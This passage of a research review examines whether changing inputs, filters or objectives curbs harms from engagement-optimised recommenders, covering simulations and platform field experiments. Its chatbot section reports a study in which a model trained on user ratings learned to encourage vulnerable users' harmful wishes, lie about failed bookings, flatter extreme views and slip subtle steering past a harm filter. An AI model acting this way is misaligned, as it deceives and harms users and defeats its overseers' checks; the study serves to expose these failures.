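| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Immediate, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The recommender that maximised long-term engagement moved users into one small region of the circle, where the items they chose had no value by the standard of their initial tastes. Maximising only immediate engagement had a similar but weaker effect on tastes.

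With the penalty, the long-term recommender chose items that users' earlier selves would have valued, and tastes stayed closer to where they began. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or by about 30 per cent, a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight but few companies would accept voluntarily. The rise in the sum is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalised recommenders were maximising that sum. The smaller change in simulated tastes is better evidence.

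Because a real platform cannot observe tastes directly, the researchers trained a second model to infer them from 7,500 simulated interaction histories, then trained recommenders against that model. The penalty still worked. The true sum was 15.52 with it and 3.36 without it. But when the researchers also used the model to grade the results, its estimate for the unpenalised recommender was 7.17, more than twice the true figure. A company that audited its recommenders this way would have ranked the two correctly but underestimated the damage.

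To penalise changes in a user's taste, a platform needs enough of that user's history to estimate the taste, so strict limits on stored history could rule out this change to the objective. The method also assumes that designers know how tastes translate into choices. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to shift tastes.

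### Swapping environments

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides the strongest case in this group that a remedy can work without changing the objective. A recommender that learns only to predict the next click may gain from making its users more predictable, but its training does not lead it to pursue that gain. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden and worry that adding another layer of optimisation may reveal it.

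Companies routinely add such layers, for example when they search for the best ranking weights. The study uses an automated version called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and makes small random changes to the copies' settings.

The main test is a small game in which a learner can cooperate each round, losing half a point immediately and gaining a full point in the next round. The learner's objective counts only the current round, so it should never cooperate. Cooperating represents giving up some reward now to change users in ways that increase reward later.

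The learners almost never cooperated on their own, but they often did under population-based training, particularly when the population was large and copying was frequent, even though the score was still the reward from a single round. A learner that had cooperated in the previous round was collecting its full point when the learners were compared, so the method was more likely to copy it. A second test, using a prediction task instead of the game, gave similar results. In both tests, the selection process produced far-sighted behaviour despite the short-sighted objective. The formal models had left open whether tuning can find strategies that no single model in the system was trained to pursue, and these results show that it can.

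The remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so the benefit of a learner's cooperation goes to the competitor that arrives next. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without population-based training. The main exception was a population of ten with copying after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

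Swapping also helped when there was no extra layer of optimisation. From a starting point chosen to make the problem possible, a Q-learning system settled into mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs without swapping and in none with it. These tests kept the rewards the same and changed only the connection between a learner's choice and its own later score.

But swapping failed in the study's simulation of a news recommender, which had ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article to a user increased that type of user's interest in the topic and affected how often they came back. With 20 learners and copying every ten steps, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Adding swapping had no significant effect on these changes. Without population-based training, swapping mainly slowed learning.

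Krueger and colleagues think the method was unsuitable because the copies diverged. All 20 began with the same users, but each learner's recommendations changed its own copy, and soon the best recommendation in one was no longer the best in another. Swapping requires copies that stay similar and do not influence one another, and enough of them that no learner returns to the same copy between comparisons. The news simulation met this last condition, with 20 copies and comparisons every ten steps, so adding more copies would probably not have solved the problem.

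A real platform would struggle to meet the other two. Its users differ from the start, and they influence each other when they share or reply to posts. To imitate swapping, a company would also have to keep moving users between versions of its recommender, so it could not measure how one version affects whether people return a month later. It would have to stop using retention to choose between versions, which is itself a change of objective.

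### A chatbot trained on user ratings

The most detailed test of filters comes from chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to earn high ratings from simulated users. A chatbot writes replies rather than selecting posts, so it can do things that a feed cannot. But the experiment has close equivalents of a recommender's objective, inputs and filter, and the researchers varied the inputs and the filter separately.

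They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training. In each round it talked to simulated users, and another language model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations became examples to imitate and the bottom sixteenth became examples to avoid. The researchers updated the chatbot on these and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising. There were four settings:

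| Setting | What users rated highly | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling or taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking help, where the booking tool always fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | Replies after they had made the risky choice and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
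| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

Not every user in a therapy-style conversation would reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues divided the users into two groups. Users in one group had profiles suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement. The rest were independent and preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were in the vulnerable group, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while treating everyone else appropriately. It got the highest ratings by treating the two groups differently.

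This pattern is difficult for item review to catch. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36 per cent chance of seeing none that involve a vulnerable user. Public benchmarks for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, also often failed to detect the harm. The harmful models often scored about the same as before training, and there was no difference when 2 per cent of users were vulnerable.

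### Taking the profile away

The obvious input restriction is to delete the profile. Williams and colleagues tried several versions of this, with half the users vulnerable.

When the user's message made the vulnerability fairly clear, the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the profile. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful. When the message was ambiguous, the chatbot struggled to tell the groups apart after one exchange but had no trouble after two. In the hardest version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot had to rely on how the conversation developed. It gave harmful replies in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of those with other users.

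The restriction therefore failed to protect vulnerable users and also exposed others to harm. The chatbot could get the missing information by talking to people, much as the political recommender got it from a few clicks.

In another version, the researchers removed any sign of gullibility from the profile. The profiles differed only in favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target users who liked red, and learned it faster than when the profile described them as gullible. No privacy rule would list favourite colour as sensitive, and nobody reviewing the inputs would have a reason to remove it. The chatbot learned to use it as a proxy because it happened to predict who would reward bad advice.

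### Adding safety data and filtering the examples

Williams and colleagues then kept the user ratings and tried to offset their effects. They first mixed in two standard safety datasets, which partly changes the objective because it adds a second source of good and bad examples. Even when safety data made up 75 per cent of the training examples, harmful behaviour in the therapy-style setting did not fall much. But the models scored better on the benchmarks, which could give a company false confidence.

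The other approach was to filter the conversations with a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, which vetoed harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. The researchers tried four designs. The first gave GPT-4o-mini a general instruction to look for harm, and the second gave it a written set of principles. The third had it score harm from 1 to 5 and removed any conversation that scored above 2. The fourth turned vetoed conversations into examples for the chatbot to avoid, which makes GPT-4o-mini's judgment part of the objective.

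Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no design was clearly best, and the benefits of the better ones did not reliably add up when they were combined. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. This avoided the bad ratings that came with admitting an error, and the judge usually did not flag it. The new behaviour was also harder to detect than lies about bookings, which customers would discover when they had no ticket.

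The researchers had expected the filter to do much better, and had given the judge more help than planned. They let the judge see the failed booking attempt and instructed it to count hiding an error from the user as deception. They found two reasons for the poor results.

In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed subtle steering, so harmful examples stayed in the training data. A better judge might fix this. In the therapy-style and political settings, the judge worked as intended, and the conversations that passed were far less harmful than the chatbot's typical output. The chatbot still learned harmful behavior from the borderline examples that remained, probably because the highest-rated of them leaned slightly towards encouragement. If each round of training pushes a little further in that direction, the chatbot can end up well beyond anything the judge would have approved.

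This second result is more relevant to keeping the same objective, because it arose even though the judge could detect the harm. However, the filter acted only on training examples. If the judge had also screened replies before users saw them, it could have blocked much of the open encouragement in those two settings, but it would still have let through most of the steering in the other two.

The experiment does not measure how often such behaviour would occur in practice, and Williams and colleagues claim only that it can emerge in plausible conditions. Outside the simulation, booking tools usually work and risky choices often turn out badly. Language models played all the users, although real users can reward flattery too, as OpenAI found when it had to withdraw a ChatGPT update in 2025. The chatbot gave only one or two replies per conversation, because training on longer conversations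 was too unstable to show a clear increase in harm.

### A ranking experiment with people

In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) replaced simulated users with paid American participants. Each participant saw a ranked list of ten news articles about the same event, from outlets ranging from the far left to the far right. Participants clicked on one article and then reported whether they would like or share it on social media. Their responses changed the order of the list for the next participant.

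Two settings controlled the ranking: the reward for likes and shares, and personalisation. An article gained one point for a click, and the researchers could add 100 more if the reader also liked or shared it. With personalisation, left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers each had a ranking based only on their own group's responses. Without it, all three groups shared one ranking. The reward is part of the ranking formula, while personalisation depends on an input, the reader's political leaning.

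In a preliminary experiment with 432 people, about half of readers at the political extremes said they would like or share the article they had clicked on, compared with 30 to 40 per cent of the others. Without the reward, every visit adds one point to an article, but with it, an average visit from a far-left reader adds about 51 points, compared with 36 from a reader who likes or shares 35 per cent of the time. The reward therefore gives people with stronger views more influence over what everyone else sees.

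The main experiment, with 1,534 participants, compared a ranking that had neither personalisation nor the reward with one that had both. With both, left- and right-wing readers clicked about 20 per cent more often on extreme articles from their own side, mostly in place of centrist ones. Clicked articles were further from the political centre on all four topics, though not significantly so for climate change. The gap between what left- and right-wing readers clicked on grew for every topic except gender policies.

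The study had only three independent runs for each version of each topic, and clicks within a run influence one another. The researchers checked whether this affected the results by grouping consecutive clicks into blocks of 10 to 50, and the pattern of significant results stayed the same. However, three runs are too few for a test that treats each run as one observation. The study measured what people clicked on, so its results are not direct evidence about affective polarization.

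Because the two settings changed together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The entire effect could have come from separating the groups, from rewarding likes and shares, or from the two together, even if neither would do much alone. To find out, the researchers would have needed two more versions, one with only personalisation and one with only the reward.

A simulation based on the behaviour of the first 432 participants compared all four versions. Personalisation and the reward each increased both extreme clicks and the gap between left and right. Personalisation widened the gap more than the reward did, and it increased extreme clicks by as much or more, depending on the topic. This is evidence for restricting inputs. If the ranking cannot use people's political leanings, everyone sees the same list, and the remaining gap comes from their own choices. In the simulation,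 withholding this one input substantially reduced extreme clicks and the gap, even though every version still ranked articles by clicks.

That conclusion depends on the simulation being right about each setting separately. Its predictions correlated closely with the human results, at 0.88 for both measures, but D'Ignazi and colleagues could compare only the two versions they had tested on people. A simulation that overstated personalisation's share of the effect and understated the reward's could have matched those results equally well.

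## Field experiments that removed personal data or personalised ranking

D'Ignazi and colleagues could only simulate the effect of withholding personal data on its own. Several platforms have run related tests on real users, but most of those tests removed more than personal data.

Alibaba and, less completely, Spotify restricted inputs by withholding personal data from a recommender whose objective was still purchases or listening. On an Indian video platform, some users received randomly chosen posts, which removed the ranking objective along with the data. Facebook, Instagram and X gave some users a chronological feed, which lists the newest posts first. This also removed the objective but kept an important piece of personal data, the list of accounts each user follows. Any change in toxic content or polarization under random or chronological delivery may come from removing the objective,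 so the experiments that used those methods can't show what data limits achieve alone.

### Shopping without a profile

The experiment closest to a pure input restriction covered 555,800 customers of Alibaba, China's largest e-commerce platform. Sun and colleagues report it in *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), and a companion paper on the same customers, Yuan, Chen and colleagues' *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (2023), describes the set-up. On an ordinary day in summer 2019, the platform randomly split customers who opened the app into two groups. The homepage recommender used product and merchant data for both groups, but used personal data (demographics and past browsing, clicks and purchases) for only one. Both groups had the same algorithm, which aimed to maximise the chance of a match between customer and product.

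Without personal data, the algorithm could recommend only popular products, as Besbes and colleagues' model would suggest. A thousand products out of about two billion listings accounted for almost 90 per cent of product views in these customers' homepage recommendations.

Customers in the group without personal data clicked on 1.1 per cent of the products they saw, compared with 4.5 per cent in the group with it. Average sales through the homepage recommendations fell by 81 per cent, from 1.363 to 0.257 per customer in the study's units. Customers made up some of the difference by using search, which the experiment did not change.

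| Average change per customer | Through recommendations | Through search | Part of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products viewed | −39.0 | +8.5 | 22% |
| Clicks | −4.4 | +0.3 | 7% |
| Sales | −1.106 | +0.584 | 53% |

The 81 per cent figure overstates how much the restriction cost the platform. Yuan and colleagues report that purchases through search rose by 6.4 per cent. If that percentage refers to sales value, a rise of 0.584 implies that customers were already spending about 9.1 through search, far more than through recommendations, and that sales through the two channels together fell by only about 5 per cent.

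Large and well-known merchants lost little, while smaller merchants with unusual products lost the most, according to a summary of the research from Sun's business school, USC Marshall (2023). Among customers, browsing and purchases fell most for women, newcomers to the site and people in smaller cities and towns. The difference between men and women may come from the change in product categories. Customers saw about 90 per cent fewer products in categories such as clothing, which the platform has to match to the person, and 300 per cent more in groceries and furniture, which sell to almost anyone. Everyone got much the same list, and it served some groups worse than others, even though withholding demographic data is sometimes proposed as a protection against unequal treatment.

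Without any personal data, the recommender also still had some influence over what people wanted, as in the formal models. Customers who saw more groceries and furniture then searched for 20 per cent more products in those categories, often with generic words, which Yuan and colleagues interpret as new demand created by the recommendations. In clothing they searched for 9 per cent more, with longer and more specific queries, apparently looking for things they already had in mind. These results do not show that Alibaba's recommender chose products in order to change what users wanted.

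The experiment lasted a day at most, so merchants had no time to respond and the company had no time to build a better substitute. Under a permanent ban, engineers would probably look for one. If the rules allowed it, they might build a recommender that learns from the current visit, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender did. The results are good evidence of how an input restriction affects match quality, but the researchers did not measure toxic content, compulsive use or polarization, so the experiment does not show whether the restriction reduces those harms.

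### Podcasts chosen from music

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a Spotify experiment on 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, the app's home screen offered them a row of ten podcasts to try. For one group, a neural network chose the row by using their music history and demographic information to predict which podcasts they would follow. The other group's row still used some personal data, because it showed the ten podcasts most popular among users of the same gender, age bracket and country. The sole aim of both versions was to increase podcast listening.

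The less personalised version still used three personal attributes, and it replaced the neural network with a simple popularity count, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of withholding data. It still gives evidence of what a detailed personal history adds when a recommender already has coarse demographics. The personalised row produced 28.9 per cent more podcast streams, which means users without it streamed about 22 per cent less. Nearly all of the difference came from more people trying a podcast at all. Holtz and colleagues estimate that people who would have listened either way streamed slightly fewer podcasts with personalisation.

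The researchers measured the variety of each person's listening with Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ s ln(s),

where s is the proportion of a user's streams that falls in a category, such as comedy or true crime, and the sum runs over thirteen categories. A user who plays only comedy scores 0. One who divides their streams equally between comedy and news scores about 0.69. Among users who played at least one podcast, the average was 11.5 per cent lower in the personalised group. Variety across users, by contrast, was 6 per cent higher. Personalisation seems to have narrowed each person's listening while making listeners less like one another.

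Holtz and colleagues warn that the first of these figures is not a causal estimate. Personalisation persuaded more people to start listening, so the listeners in the two groups differed, and a newcomer who samples a single podcast in one category scores 0 for variety. Earlier field experiments they cite disagree. One found that personalisation narrowed individual consumption, and another that it left individual variety unchanged or slightly greater while concentrating purchases overall. The effect on variety probably depends on the algorithm and the catalogue. Podcast categories are also a poor measure of polarization, since a user who listens only to news may hear every side of an argument.

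### Random posts for two million people

The largest of these experiments took place on a TikTok-like platform in India with about 200 million monthly users. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) gives it the pseudonym TipTop. The platform's recommender normally maximises the time users spend on it. From February 2023 until the end of the year, a random 1 per cent of users, about two million people, received random posts in their chosen language. A comparison group of about six million kept the usual feed. Users had agreed to such tests in the platform's terms but did not know they were taking part, so they were not volunteers.

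Every day, the platform replaced the list of numbers representing each treated user's tastes with random numbers close to the average user's. The recommender kept running, but scores based on random numbers don't predict what anyone will engage with, so in practice the change removed the objective as well as the personal data. The popularity of the posts confirms this. The posts shown to treated users had, on average, less than half as many views as those in the usual feed. By contrast, Alibaba's algorithm, which lost personal data but kept its goal, moved towards the most popular products.

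Kalra analysed the first month for 231,814 users who read Hindi and had viewed at least 200 posts in December 2022. A Google classifier scored the text of each post for toxicity, meaning roughly how likely the text was to make someone leave a discussion. Most of the toxic political posts attacked India's Muslim minority.

| Average per user in the first month | Usual feed | Random feed | Change |
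|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the platform | about 7 hours | about 4.5 hours | −35% |
| Posts viewed | 247 | 211 | −14% |
| Toxic posts viewed | 18.8 | 13.8 | −27% |
| Posts shared | 18.4 | 12.0 | −35% |
| Toxic posts shared | 0.47 | 0.38 | −20% |
| Toxic posts shared per toxic post viewed | 0.040 | 0.047 | +18% |

The 27 per cent fall in toxic views came mainly from people viewing fewer posts of every kind, with those who had seen the most toxic content cutting back the most. The toxic share of posts viewed by the average user fell only from 7.4 to 6.8 per cent. In the abstract of a later talk, *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* (2026), Kalra attributes the fall in toxic views mainly to reduced platform use among the users who had seen the most toxic content.

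The data on sharing are even weaker evidence of a change in behaviour. Treated users shared 35 per cent fewer posts overall but only 20 per cent fewer toxic ones, so a larger proportion of the posts they shared were toxic.

Random delivery also shifted some exposure to toxic posts from one group of users to another. Kalra sorted users into fifths by how toxic their feeds had been before the experiment. In the top fifth, users with the normal feed saw 38 toxic posts in the month, and random delivery cut this by 49 per cent. In the bottom fifth, it raised the number from 10 to 13. A personalised feed shows fewer toxic posts to people who avoid them, and the bottom fifth lost that protection. They didn't share more toxic posts or use the platform less. The top fifth viewed 23 per cent fewer posts and shared 34 per cent fewer toxic ones.

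Some of the top fifth's exposure to toxic content may have moved to other companies' feeds. In a survey of 8,387 users after the experiment, treated users with a taste for toxic content reported spending more time on other video apps, though the evidence is only suggestive (p = 0.06). Kalra did not observe what people watched elsewhere, so toxic views across all apps could have fallen by less than 27 per cent.

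Kalra estimates that random delivery for everyone would cost TipTop about 4 million rupees in advertising revenue in the first month (about $48,000 at the paper's exchange rate). This is surprisingly little for a platform of this size, partly because TipTop's advertising price is very low. The estimate also counts only the posts that users no longer viewed, so it leaves out the revenue lost when users never come back.

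### Whose tastes?

Kalra's explanation is that people arrive with largely fixed preferences and the recommender serves them. In the accompanying model, a user chooses what proportion of their shared posts will be toxic by balancing their own taste against what they take to be normal in their social group, which they infer from the feed. This gives

s = q^θ × p^(1−θ),

where s is the toxic proportion of what the user shares, q is the toxic proportion of the feed and p is the user's own taste. The parameter θ measures the feed's influence. At θ = 0 the user ignores the feed, and at θ = 1 the user copies it. Kalra estimates θ at 0.16.

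Suppose that 8 per cent of a user's feed is toxic and that this matches the user's taste. If the platform halves the proportion to 4 per cent, the formula predicts that toxic posts will fall from 8 to about 7.2 per cent of what the user shares. For a user who copied the feed, they would fall to 4 per cent. In this model, a recommender that maximises the number of posts viewed sets the toxic proportion of the feed (q) equal to the proportion the user prefers (p), so it does not shift the user's tastes.

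The 18 per cent rise in toxic shares per toxic view fits this account, since people who want to forward such posts forward a larger fraction of them when they see fewer. Kalra describes users as seeking out toxic content, and treated users did search more often. But posts found through search made up only 0.01 per cent of views and 0.004 per cent of shares, so any seeking consisted almost entirely of choosing among the posts in the feed.

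However, the experiment can't establish where the tastes came from. Kalra infers them from behaviour in December 2022, when the recommender had already been choosing these users' posts, in many cases for months. If it had made some people fonder of anti-Muslim posts by then, the model would treat the result as a fixed preference. Kenton and colleagues' objection to click models trained on past clicks is the same. The recommender may have helped create a taste even if that taste is slow to fade after a month of random posts.

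In the survey, taken after almost eleven months of random delivery, treated and untreated users had indistinguishable political attitudes, and the sample was large enough to rule out differences of 5 percentage points or more. This counts against the idea that removing the recommender soon changes people's politics. It is weaker evidence about whether TipTop had influenced their politics before, because the users whose feeds changed most had also cut back on TipTop and reported spending more time on other video apps.

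Only one user in a hundred received random posts, so the experiment also gave anyone who made toxic posts for attention almost the same reason to continue. The random posts came from a pool of posts made for an engagement ranking. Creators might make different posts if the whole platform changed, but an experiment on individual users can't detect that effect.

Kalra uses the model to simulate feeds that mix random and personalised posts. When 60 per cent of the feed is random, toxic sharing falls among the users most drawn to it, mostly because they change what they share. At 80 per cent or more, it falls mostly because they leave. A partly random feed might therefore keep some of the benefit with a smaller drop in use, but TipTop did not test this prediction, which depends on θ and on tastes staying fixed.

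### Newest posts first

Academics and Meta ran the best-known experiment with chronological feeds around the November 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues published it in 2023 as *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* For three months, some consenting users of Facebook and Instagram saw the newest posts first while others kept the usual ranking. The chronological group spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook.

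None of this produced a detectable change in affective polarization, issue polarization or political knowledge. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists the experiment with other Meta experiments that had no detectable effect on political attitudes, including ones that disabled resharing or demoted like-minded sources.

Kalra has two reservations about the Meta studies. The participants had agreed to take part, so they may not resemble other users. A chronological feed also still reflects each user's network, because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows only fierce partisans will still see their posts, whatever the order. The null result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if people saw a different set of posts.

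A more damaging criticism comes from *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, but Do They?* (2024), in which Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues point out that Facebook temporarily changed its ranking during the experiment to slow false claims of voter fraud after the election. These emergency changes reduced the misinformation seen by the comparison group, which had the normal ranking. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the algorithm may protect people from untrustworthy sources better than a chronological feed does only in its emergency version, though readers of the original paper could conclude that it does so generally.

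The experiment is still a fair comparison between a chronological feed and the ranking Facebook was running at the time, but it can't support a general claim about the company's usual ranking and misinformation. The criticism has less force against the polarization result, because Bagchi and colleagues' evidence is about misinformation in the feed, not attitudes. Still, if the emergency measures also made the normal feed less divisive, the two groups' feeds would have differed less than usual, and a real effect on polarization would have been harder to detect. As happened here, a company can change its ranking during a study, and outside researchers then have to discover the change.

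Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues report a different result for X in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In 2023, they randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased users' engagement and shifted their political opinions towards conservative positions. Switching the other way had no comparable effect on opinion, and neither switch changed affective polarization.

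Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm promoted conservative content, and users who saw it began to follow conservative activists. They kept following these accounts after the algorithm was turned off. A chronological feed retains only one piece of personal data, the list of accounts a user follows, so the activists' posts continued to appear and part of the algorithm's influence remained.

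This may explain the null result at Meta, whose participants had mostly used a ranked feed for years before the experiment turned it off. If ranking changes opinions or networks early and the changes last, switching it off for three months would show little effect even if ranking had already had a large one. This remains a conjecture for Facebook and Instagram, because nobody there ran the reverse test of giving a ranked feed to people who had never had one. X under Elon Musk may also have favoured conservative posts for reasons other than engagement. The shift in opinion on X would then be evidence about that company's choices, not about engagement ranking in general.

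### Lower use as a cost or a benefit

The table sets what each platform removed against the harms and costs that researchers measured.

| Platform | Removed | Harms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Personal data | None of the four harms measured | Click rate down by three quarters; homepage sales down 81%, about half of that recovered through search |
| Spotify | Music history | None of the four harms measured | About 22% fewer podcast streams |
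| TipTop | Personal data and objective | Toxic views down 27%, though up for users who had seen the least; no change in political attitudes | Time down 35% |
| Facebook and Instagram | Objective | Less uncivil content on Facebook; more from untrustworthy sources on both; no change in affective polarization | Much less time on the platforms |
| X | Objective | No change in affective polarization | Mixed effects on engagement |

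None of these experiments measured how withholding data alone affects toxic content or polarization; the ones that measured these outcomes also removed the objective. Random delivery removed more than any data restriction would, yet it lowered the toxic share of the average TipTop user's feed by less than one percentage point. Withholding data alone would probably not do much better on that platform, especially since a recommender still optimized for engagement would probably show the most popular posts, whatever their tone.

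The effect on compulsive use is harder to judge. People spent less time on the feed under random and chronological delivery, and for someone who can't put the phone down, a duller feed may be a relief. Kalra interprets the fall as evidence that users value personalisation because it saves them the trouble of finding posts they like. But as Kleinberg and colleagues' model showed, researchers can't tell from usage figures alone whether a feed is less useful or just easier to leave. They would have to ask people whether they were glad of the time they got back. Kalra collected survey answers on mental health at the end of the eleven months, but the 2025 paper leaves their analysis to later work.

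## Field experiments that changed the content while the ranking goal stayed

The experiments above withheld data from the recommender or stopped it from ranking by engagement. An operator can also keep the same data and goal but add, hide or demote posts. Users then react to a different feed, and the recommender trains on their reactions with the same goal as before. Its later rankings may reinforce the operator's changes, have no effect on them or counteract them.

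The effect of a correction depends largely on whether it stays in place. A filter acts on every feed for as long as the operator keeps it running. After a temporary correction ends, it can affect the feed only through what the recommender learned while it was in place, or through lasting changes in the users.

### A reminder to go to sleep

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users, ran a one-off campaign in which twenty-eight celebrities told viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Their clips were friendly and mostly under thirty seconds long, and the platform promoted the campaign as a contribution to users' well-being. From 29 April to 6 May, it raised the clips' ranking scores at night for a random tenth of its users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these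 users with 100,000 of the others.

The platform normally scores a video by weighting predictions such as viewing time, likes and shares. For treated users, the score of a reminder clip became

Score = f(user, video, context) + b × I.

Here f is the normal score and b is a positive constant that the platform did not disclose. I equals 1 between 1 and 5 a.m. if the user has not yet received a reminder, and 0 otherwise. The boost could therefore add at most one clip to a user's feed, and the platform serves the average user about 400 videos a day.

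The term b temporarily changed the ranking formula, but it applied only to these clips and ended with the campaign. Total engagement remained the platform's central metric throughout. The weeks after the campaign therefore show how users and the recommender behaved under the original formula.

The reminder clips reached only 18.48 per cent of treated users, compared with 2.26 per cent of the control group. Among people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. that week, the rates were almost equal, at 1.87 and 1.78 per cent, which suggests that the boost worked only at night, as intended.

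The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent, or a little over two minutes a day for someone who spends the typical 1.8 hours on the platform. These averages include the large majority who saw no reminder. Among people who received a reminder because of the boost, Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93 per cent. That is a remarkably large effect for a single short clip, which is a good reason to replicate the study.

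The table gives the difference between the two groups in selected weeks. The figures for the campaign week differ slightly from those above because they come from weekly data.

| | Campaign week | Week 1 after | Week 4 after | Week 8 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-night use | +13.8% | +6.9% | +5.0% | +3.6% |
| Total use | +2.1% | +0.9% | +0.9% | No significant difference |

The rise in late-night use was clearly significant in all eight weeks. The evidence on total use is weaker, since the effect was significant at the 5 per cent level only in weeks 3 to 5 and was undetectable from week 7. The reminders may have worked for some people. Among users who had not used the app late at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2 per cent lower in the treated group, though this could easily be chance.

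### A taste the system had missed

Luo and colleagues think that the campaign corrected a mistake in the recommender. If a recommender underestimates someone's interest in a topic, it rarely shows them that topic, so they have few chances to prove the estimate wrong. The boost showed such people a clip about going to bed that featured a celebrity. The system counted watching it as interest in celebrity videos and began to recommend more videos of related kinds.

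Their model represents the user's true taste for a topic as θ, the share of the feed that would suit them best, and the system's estimate of it as m. After a period of use, the estimate becomes

m′ = (1 − ω)m + ωθ,

where ω lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the data are more informative. The platform updates its recommendations only if m′ differs from m by more than some threshold, which represents the cost of retraining and similar obstacles. Luo and colleagues call the range below this threshold the inaction zone.

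Suppose, using invented numbers, that the system gives a user 10 per cent celebrity videos when 30 per cent would suit them best, and that the threshold is 5 percentage points. If ordinary viewing gives an ω of 0.1, the estimate rises only to 12 per cent and the feed stays the same. If a campaign raises ω to 0.5, the estimate rises to 20 per cent, and so does the share of celebrity videos in the feed. That share stays at 20 per cent after the campaign ends because no later data contradict the new estimate.

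This account depends on the threshold, because without it ordinary viewing would gradually close the gap. Such a threshold is plausible for this platform, which updates its models in batches, but less plausible for a system like Instagram's Explore, whose models Meta can retrain every hour.

The main evidence for learning is that the feed changed during the campaign and the change lasted. The share of games videos among recommendations rose by 3.9 per cent in relative terms, from 3.92 per cent to about 4.07 per cent, and was still up by the same amount over the next eight weeks. The shares of anime and sports also rose, while those of books and current affairs fell. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in celebrity fans' feeds tended to gain most.

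However, the share of celebrity entertainment rose by 1.5 per cent during the campaign and 0.6 per cent afterwards, much less than the share of games. If the system had detected a hidden taste for celebrities, that category should have gained the most.

Luo and colleagues also predicted that the campaign would give the system the most new information about people who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content, since it could probably already identify the enthusiasts and the uninterested. The estimates roughly fit this prediction, with the largest relative gain in celebrity recommendations, 1.7 per cent, in the middle fifth of users, but none of the differences between groups was statistically significant.

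### Adverts and late nights

The clips might instead have worked as adverts for celebrities and made users keener on that kind of video. If so, users should have become more likely to watch celebrity-related videos when the feed offered them. Luo and colleagues found that treated users became slightly more likely to watch what they were shown in almost every category, and the increase was not significantly larger in celebrity-related categories. They attribute the increase to the system choosing better videos within each category. They accept that the clips could have made people fonder of the platform in general, though treated users did not watch more live streams, which are outside the short-video feed.

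Habit is another possible explanation. Luo and colleagues object that it would repeat old viewing patterns instead of changing the mix of categories.

Yet habit could explain much of the data. If a clip keeps someone up an extra half hour, they might stay up again the next night, and the effect would then fade over several weeks, as it did. The platform's scores also depend on the time of day, so a person who watches more at 2 a.m. might get more games and anime even if the system's estimate of their tastes didn't change. But the gain in games lasted after the rise in late-night use had halved, which counts against this explanation.

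The platform could have tested whether the increase in late-night use lasted because the recommender learned or because users formed a habit, by keeping reactions to the reminders out of the training data for half of the treated users. If late-night use had risen as much and for as long in that half, the recommender's learning would not be the cause. The random assignment gives good evidence that the campaign increased late-night use, but without such a test, the evidence that the recommender's learning made the increase last is weaker.

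### Fewer reshares and fewer like-minded sources

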